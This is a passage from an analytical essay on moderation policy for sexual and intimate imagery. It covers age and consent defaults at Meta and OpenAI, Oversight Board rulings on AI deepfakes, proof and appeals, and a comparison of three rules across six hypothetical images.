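All platforms that host users' content would also have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM, with exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. This makes mistakes about age much more serious, because someone who posts a picture of a 19-year-old could permanently lose an account if a moderator thinks she is 17. Under the formula, a service should be more certain before it bans someone than before it removes a picture.

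### Facebook's instruction to assume adulthood

In March 2022, The New York Times reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had told its moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure of someone's age (Keller, 2022, *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?*). Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy. She attributed it to concern for the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults (The Independent, *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*).

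The default mainly affected what happened after a moderator identified an image as sexual. Engadget explained that Facebook reported suspected images of children to the national clearinghouse, which referred them to the police, whereas Facebook might only remove an image of an adult. Mistaking an adult for a child could therefore put an innocent person under investigation. Some moderators objected to the default because mistaking a child for an adult could leave that child unidentified.

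OpenAI made the opposite choice when it instructed its 2025 classifier to label borderline cases as children. Facebook had reason to demand more certainty, because its label could start a criminal inquiry, whereas OpenAI's stopped someone from editing a photograph. But that justifies a higher threshold for reporting, not a blanket assumption of adulthood. A moderator who thinks there is a 45% chance that a picture shows an abused child has a good reason to send it to a specialist, and a default of "adult" discourages this.

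Meta later adopted a stricter default on a related question. In May 2024, it clarified that its ban on adult nudity covers all photorealistic imagery, and that it presumes an image is photorealistic when this is unclear. One of its stated aims was to prevent the sharing of underage content. The change let Meta remove realistic AI nudes without deciding how old the subject was, but Meta still had to decide which ones to report.

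### AI generation as evidence that nobody consented

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Its rulings on those posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (July 2024) decided two cases about AI nudes, one resembling a public figure from India and the other an American one. Meta had left the first on Instagram and removed the second from Facebook. The Board held that both images had to be removed.

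Meta's rule on intimate images then required a sign that the subject had not consented, such as a vengeful caption, a media report of a leak or a complaint from the subject. Moderators applying a separate rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" presumed that she had not consented. The Board recommended combining the two rules and treating evidence of AI generation or manipulation as a sign of non-consent in itself.

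A woman who wants a nude picture of herself can use a camera, while someone who lacks her cooperation needs a generator or an editing program. If most consensual pictures come from cameras, it is reasonable to infer that a picture made by using AI on a real person's likeness is more likely to be non-consensual. The Board had no measurement of how much more likely. It cited an estimate that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake videos were women, but that figure does not measure how many of them consented.

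The Board accepted that its approach would occasionally remove an image that someone had made consensually. It refused to go further and presume that all intimate images are non-consensual, because this would remove too many lawful posts and Meta's automated tools could not apply it. It also rejected labels as a substitute for removal.

#### When the unknown fact is identity

A default about consent doesn't help if the company assumes the person is invented. In 2026, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* dealt with an Instagram clip of a woman in a form-fitting dress. A user complained that it was an AI imitation of a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account. Meta kept the video up for adults because it had no indication that the woman was "a real person." Meta told the Board a report from her would have been enough to remove the clip.

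The Board overturned the decision and described AI impersonation as "non-consensual by default." It also said Meta had never properly adopted the 2024 recommendation. Meta had added AI-generated images to its rule on intimate imagery, but still didn't count the use of AI as a sign of non-consent. In its response, *Consent at the Centre*, the human rights group WITNESS welcomed a default that doesn't depend on a report from the person depicted.

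Meta discounted reports from friends because strangers could make false claims about pictures that consenting adults had shared. That risk is real, but Ofcom was more willing to accept it. The Board proposed a compromise in which users name trusted friends or relatives who can report on their behalf. This would help someone who is still on Instagram and plans ahead, but it would have helped the woman in this case only if she had named someone before closing her account. The Board also considered matching faces automatically but rejected it because of the risks to privacy and the potential for surveillance and bias.

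The Board drew opposite inferences from AI use in its two decisions. When a real woman is recognizable, AI generation suggests that she did not consent. But if nothing else connects the video to a real person, the Board said, the poster's disclosure that he used AI may support the conclusion that the woman shown doesn't exist. This is sensible, but it could benefit a forger who discloses the AI use and leaves out the victim's name. The disclosure should carry little weight once someone credibly identifies her.

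### When proof should lift a block

A provider can sometimes ask for proof instead of blocking or allowing an image outright. Suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, and that obtaining conclusive proof is a quarter as bad as a wrong block. Asking is then the best option whenever the chance of a violation is between about 0.25% and 75%. Below that range, allowing the image is better, and above it, blocking is better. A good way for users to rebut a suspected violation can therefore matter more than the exact threshold, provided that honest users can supply the proof.

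Which proof should count depends on the rule and on who is in the image:

- **Actual age.** Reliable proof that the person in a photograph was an adult when it was taken should lift a block under an actual-age rule. The user must also show that the document belongs to the person pictured.
- **Apparent age.** The user can argue only that the software or reviewer misjudged the picture.
- **Consent.** The evidence should come from the person depicted and cover the particular use. If she later withdraws her consent, the block should return for future copies.

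Ofcom applied a strict version of this principle to defenses. A user's own claim to be holding an indecent image of a child for a criminal investigation was not enough to rebut the presumption of illegality. Services were to assume that the defense did not apply unless they had "very strong evidence" that it did. Genuine investigators would seldom need to keep such material on a public service, so this default would harm few honest users.

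A generator that answers in seconds can rarely accept good proof, because checking a document, matching it to a face and protecting the resulting data all take time. Most users would also rather abandon an image than hand over a passport. If the image shows someone else, the provider would have to contact that person. They can't approve the exact image before it exists, but the provider could hold it until they had seen it.

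The practical alternative is to collect evidence before the request. The 23-year-old could verify her age and face once, and the provider could then allow ordinary edits of her own portraits without guessing her age each time. Sora 2 similarly obtained permission in advance. The drawback is that the provider must keep a link between a verified person and her pictures.

### What an appeal can repair

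Appeals work best when new evidence can correct the mistake behind a decision. A performer can show that a removed film is hers, or a user can show that the "child" in a photograph was 25. The service can then restore the post or the account. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends telling people whether a human or a machine made the decision and letting them supply context that the reviewer may have missed.

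Under an appearance-based rule, an appeal can still judge appearance more accurately. A provider could show the disputed picture to several reviewers who have not seen the first decision and ask how old the person looks. That would correct a software error about a woman who plainly looks 30, but it would not help a 23-year-old who does look 16.

When a provider refuses a request, there is no content for an appeal to restore. If the provider grants the appeal a week later, the shop owner can make her advertisement, but the sale may be over. A correction that applies to her next request would be more useful. Providers can also learn from successful appeals, but the share that succeed is a poor measure of the error rate. Many people who are denied a lawful sexual image will be too embarrassed to complain, and people whom a filter failed to protect may not know that the image exists.

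For a published deepfake, delay does harm that a later decision can't undo. In the Indian case, Meta automatically closed the original report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and it closed the user's appeal the same way. It also automatically closed an appeal from the person who posted the American image. Meta told the Board that it could close any report this way, except one about CSAM, if its software did not detect a high likelihood of a violation. In effect, Meta's default was to leave each picture as it was, so the Indian image stayed up and the American one stayed down without anyone considering the appeals.

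### Three rules applied to six cases

The choice of rule is easier to judge by its results when the facts are known. Suppose all six images below are sexual or intimate enough for the rules to apply.

The appearance-only rule forbids an image if someone in it looks under 18, or if viewers would take it for an intimate photograph of a real person they recognize. The facts-only rule forbids an image made from the likeness of a real person who is under 18 or has not consented. The third rule forbids any image that either of the first two forbids.

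| Image | Appearance only | Facts only | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 23-year-old who looks 16 edits her own photograph | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An invented woman is said to be 23 but looks 16 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A drawn character is said to be 23 but looks 12 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Someone alters a photograph of a real 16-year-old so that she looks 25 | Allowed, unless viewers recognize her | Forbidden | Forbidden |
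| An adult agrees to a realistic deepfake of herself | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An invented adult happens to look like a real woman | Forbidden if viewers recognize her | Allowed | Forbidden if viewers recognize her |

Defenders of the appearance-only rule readily accept the results for the invented woman and the drawn character, since their rule exists to cover people who have no date of birth. Some would exempt the drawing because nobody could mistake it for a photograph. Defenders can also accept the refusal of the 23-year-old's edit as a drawback of treating similar pictures alike.

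The altered image of the 16-year-old is a difficult case for defenders of appearance-based rules. Someone has turned a real child's photograph into a sexual image, and the rule may permit it because the forger made her look older. Defenders can reply that the image does less damage if nobody connects it with her, but she may still know about it, and so does the person who made it. The consenting adult is also a difficult case for them. Their best argument is that a provider can't tell whether she consented, but that argument fails once she can prove she did.

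The facts-only rule is easiest to defend in those two cases, because it protects the 16-year-old however old she looks and leaves the adult in control of her own likeness. Its defenders can also argue that the invented woman's picture has no victim, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Free Speech Coalition*. The rule becomes much harder to defend as the apparent age falls, because it also allows a photorealistic image of an invented 8-year-old. Most defenders would need a separate law, such as one on obscenity, to avoid that result.

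An image that resembles a real woman by accident is a smaller problem for them. They can require its removal once she gives notice, but this adds a test of appearance to a rule meant to avoid one.

The main advantage of the either-one rule is that it prohibits both the altered image of the 16-year-old and the image of the invented 8-year-old. Its defenders accept that it also forbids harmless pictures, and many people would agree with them when the only consequence is a refused prompt. The hardest cases for them are the 23-year-old's edit and the consenting adult's deepfake, because the only real person in each picture is an adult who wants it. The rule is also hard to defend as a basis for punishment, because the maker of the accidental lookalike would be liable for a resemblance he could not have known about.

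The facts-only column looks permissive partly because the table includes facts that a provider doesn't have. If a generator requires proof of consent but has no way to receive it, it will refuse requests made with the depicted adult's consent as well as those made without it. The facts-only rule will then forbid the same deepfake as the appearance-only rule.
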